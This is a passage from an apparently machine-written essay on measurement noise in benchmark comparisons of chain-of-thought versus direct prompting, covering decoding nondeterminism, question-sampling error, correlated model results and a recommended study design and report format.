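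The three runs by Kancheti and colleagues differ slightly, although a random seed should make no difference with greedy decoding, as *There Is No Neutral Harness* (2026) notes of its own tests. The arithmetic can vary slightly with the hardware and with how many prompts the software processes together, and a tiny difference can change which of two almost equally probable tokens is chosen. In an example from *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026), Qwen3-8B received the same prompt alone and in a batch of eight, and the two replies diverged at the 58th token. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) found that accuracy varied across 12 hardware and batch settings, and varied more for reasoning models. A longer reply has more chances to diverge. For Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the spread between runs was larger with CoT than without it on twelve of the thirteen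 spatial benchmarks and the same on the other.

MMVP, one of those benchmarks, has 300 questions, and its results show how different the two kinds of noise can be. The counts of correct answers in the table were reconstructed from the reported averages and spreads.

| Qwen2.5-VL-7B on MMVP | Without CoT | With CoT |
|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy (%) | 75.78 | 72.44 |
| Correct answers in the three runs | 226, 228, 228 | 215, 217, 220 |
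| Spread between runs (points) | 0.32 | 0.68 |
| Standard error from the choice of 300 questions (points) | 2.5 | 2.6 |

CoT lowered accuracy by 3.3 points, or ten questions. The error from the choice of questions is about four times the larger spread. If 10% of the answers changed between prompts, the 95% interval runs from a loss of 6.9 points to a gain of 0.2, and if 20% changed, it runs from a loss of 8.4 to a gain of 1.7, so both intervals include zero. Treating the spreads as the full uncertainty would make the loss seem beyond doubt, because it is more than four times their combined size of 0.75 points.

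Greedy decoding makes repeated runs agree, but it can increase the variance between questions. Suppose a model has a 60% chance of answering one true-or-false question correctly and a 40% chance on another. At an ordinary temperature, its average scores over many runs would be 0.6 and 0.4. With greedy decoding, it would score 1 on the first question and 0 on the second in every run. In Miller's example, where these chances are spread evenly from 0 to 1, greedy decoding triples the variance between questions, from 1/12 to 1/4. Miller therefore advises against lowering the temperature to reduce noise.

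It is better to run each question several times at the normal temperature and treat its average score as one observation. In one of Miller's examples, with 198 questions, using ten runs instead of one reduces the smallest detectable difference from 13.2 points to 7.5. The same formula implies that no number of runs could bring it below about 6.6. Wang found that at temperatures from 0.7 to 1, the noise between runs usually exceeds the noise between questions when two models answer the same questions, so averaging can help a lot. Jin and colleagues used a temperature of 0.7 and one reply per item because of limited computing power. Repeated runs would probably have made their results for individual models noticeably more precise.

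In *ReasonBENCH*, Potatmitis, Ramani and colleagues (2025) ran 10 reasoning methods and 12 models 30 times each on six text tasks. On one task, the best method beat the runner-up in only 77% of paired runs, so a single run of each would give the wrong order almost a quarter of the time. Results varied about as much at temperature 0 as at 0.7. Differences between runs accounted for only 1.2% of the variance across methods and 0.6% across models, while questions, tasks and their interactions with the system accounted for most of it. About a quarter was unexplained, presumably including randomness in individual replies, so the small percentages do not show that one reply per question is enough.

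### When every model moves the same way

In the medical comparison by Wu, Yang and colleagues, all seven models had lower average accuracy with CoT. If each average were equally likely to rise or fall, independently of the others, all seven would move in the same direction 1.6% of the time. Accuracy also fell in 34 of the 35 pairs of model and benchmark, which would be almost impossible if the same assumptions held for each pair.

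The models answered the same questions, so their results are not independent. On a single benchmark where CoT has no effect, the chance that all seven models move the same way is 13% if the correlation between their changes in accuracy (ρ) is 0.3, and 25% if it is 0.5. Agreement on one benchmark is therefore much weaker evidence than it appears. The medical result is convincing because it recurs on five benchmarks with different questions. For sampling error to explain it, all five samples would have to be skewed in the same direction.

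Agreement across benchmarks cannot rule out causes that all 35 cells share. Every model received the same two prompts, and the same scoring method may have marked longer answers as wrong in every cell. The table is strong evidence that this CoT prompt scored lower than this direct prompt on medical questions. It is weaker evidence that reasoning itself was responsible, and testing seven more models with the same prompts would not strengthen it.

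The spatial results from Kancheti and colleagues are less uniform. Average accuracy fell for seven of the eight ordinary models, which would happen by chance 7% of the time even if the models were independent. Testing one model across benchmarks is more informative because the questions differ. The 3-, 7- and 72-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5-VL lost accuracy on ten, eleven and twelve of the thirteen benchmarks, respectively (p = 0.09, 0.02 and 0.003). These tests ignore the size of each loss, and the three versions share both their questions and much of their training, so the p-values can't be combined as if they came from three independent studies.

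### An adequate design and report

More questions, prompts, models and runs each reduce a different error, so the best use of computing power depends on which error is largest. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) separates errors that shrink with averaging over more questions, wordings or runs from the effects of fixed choices such as the model, the temperature and the scoring method. To learn how much a fixed choice matters, researchers have to try alternatives and report the results. *Brittlebench* (2026) divides the variance of text benchmark scores into parts due to questions, prompt changes and runs.

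Ismithdeen and colleagues tested InternVL2.5-38B on MMStar with four CoT wordings, and the scores had a standard deviation of 4.1 points. Sampling 1,500 questions adds an error of about 1.2 points if 20% of answers change. With one CoT wording, the combined error is √(4.1² + 1.2²), or 4.3 points. Doubling the number of questions would lower it only to 4.2, while averaging over four wordings would lower it to about 2.4. GPT-4o's scores varied by only 1.1 points across the same four wordings, so extra questions would help it about as much as extra wordings.

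A study that aims to detect an effect of about 3 points could follow this plan:

1. Before running anything, name one or two main comparisons, such as the average effect on perception tasks and on reasoning tasks. Label everything else exploratory.
2. Collect about 1,800 items for each main comparison, from several benchmarks and preferably with one question per image.
3. Write four direct and four CoT wordings with identical instructions about the form of the answer. Do any tuning on separate items.
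4. Run every item once with every wording at the model's normal temperature. The four replies per condition also average out much of the randomness between runs. Repeat one wording on a subset of items to measure that randomness separately.
5. Compute the interval with a bootstrap that draws whole images, or with a mixed-effects model that includes the response terms. Apply Holm's correction to the main comparisons and the false discovery rate to the exploratory table.

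Spare computing power is usually better used on new questions than on more runs of the old ones, because a new question reduces both noise from the choice of questions and noise from random variation between runs. Testing a second model family is also more useful than testing a third size of the same family.

The report for each model and main comparison can be short. The numbers below are invented.

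| What to report | Example |
|---|---|
| Items and images | 1,800 questions about 1,800 images |
| Accuracy, direct → CoT, main pair of wordings | 65.0% → 62.5% |
| Answers corrected and spoiled by CoT | 157 and 202 |
| Difference and 95% interval | −2.5 points (−4.6 to −0.4) |
| Exact p-value, before and after Holm's correction for two main comparisons | 0.020, 0.040 |
| Differences with the other three pairs of wordings | −4.1, −1.8 and −0.9 points |
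| Replies without a readable answer, direct and CoT | 9 and 31 |

The last row shows that CoT produced 22 more unreadable replies than direct answering, so format problems could account for up to half of the net loss of 45 answers.

Researchers should also publish a file with one row per reply, giving the item, image, model, wording, run and score. Wang recommends that benchmark developers release question-level results so that outsiders can measure the noise. For CoT, readers could also use the file to group the items differently, apply another correction, or calculate the correlation ρ between models.
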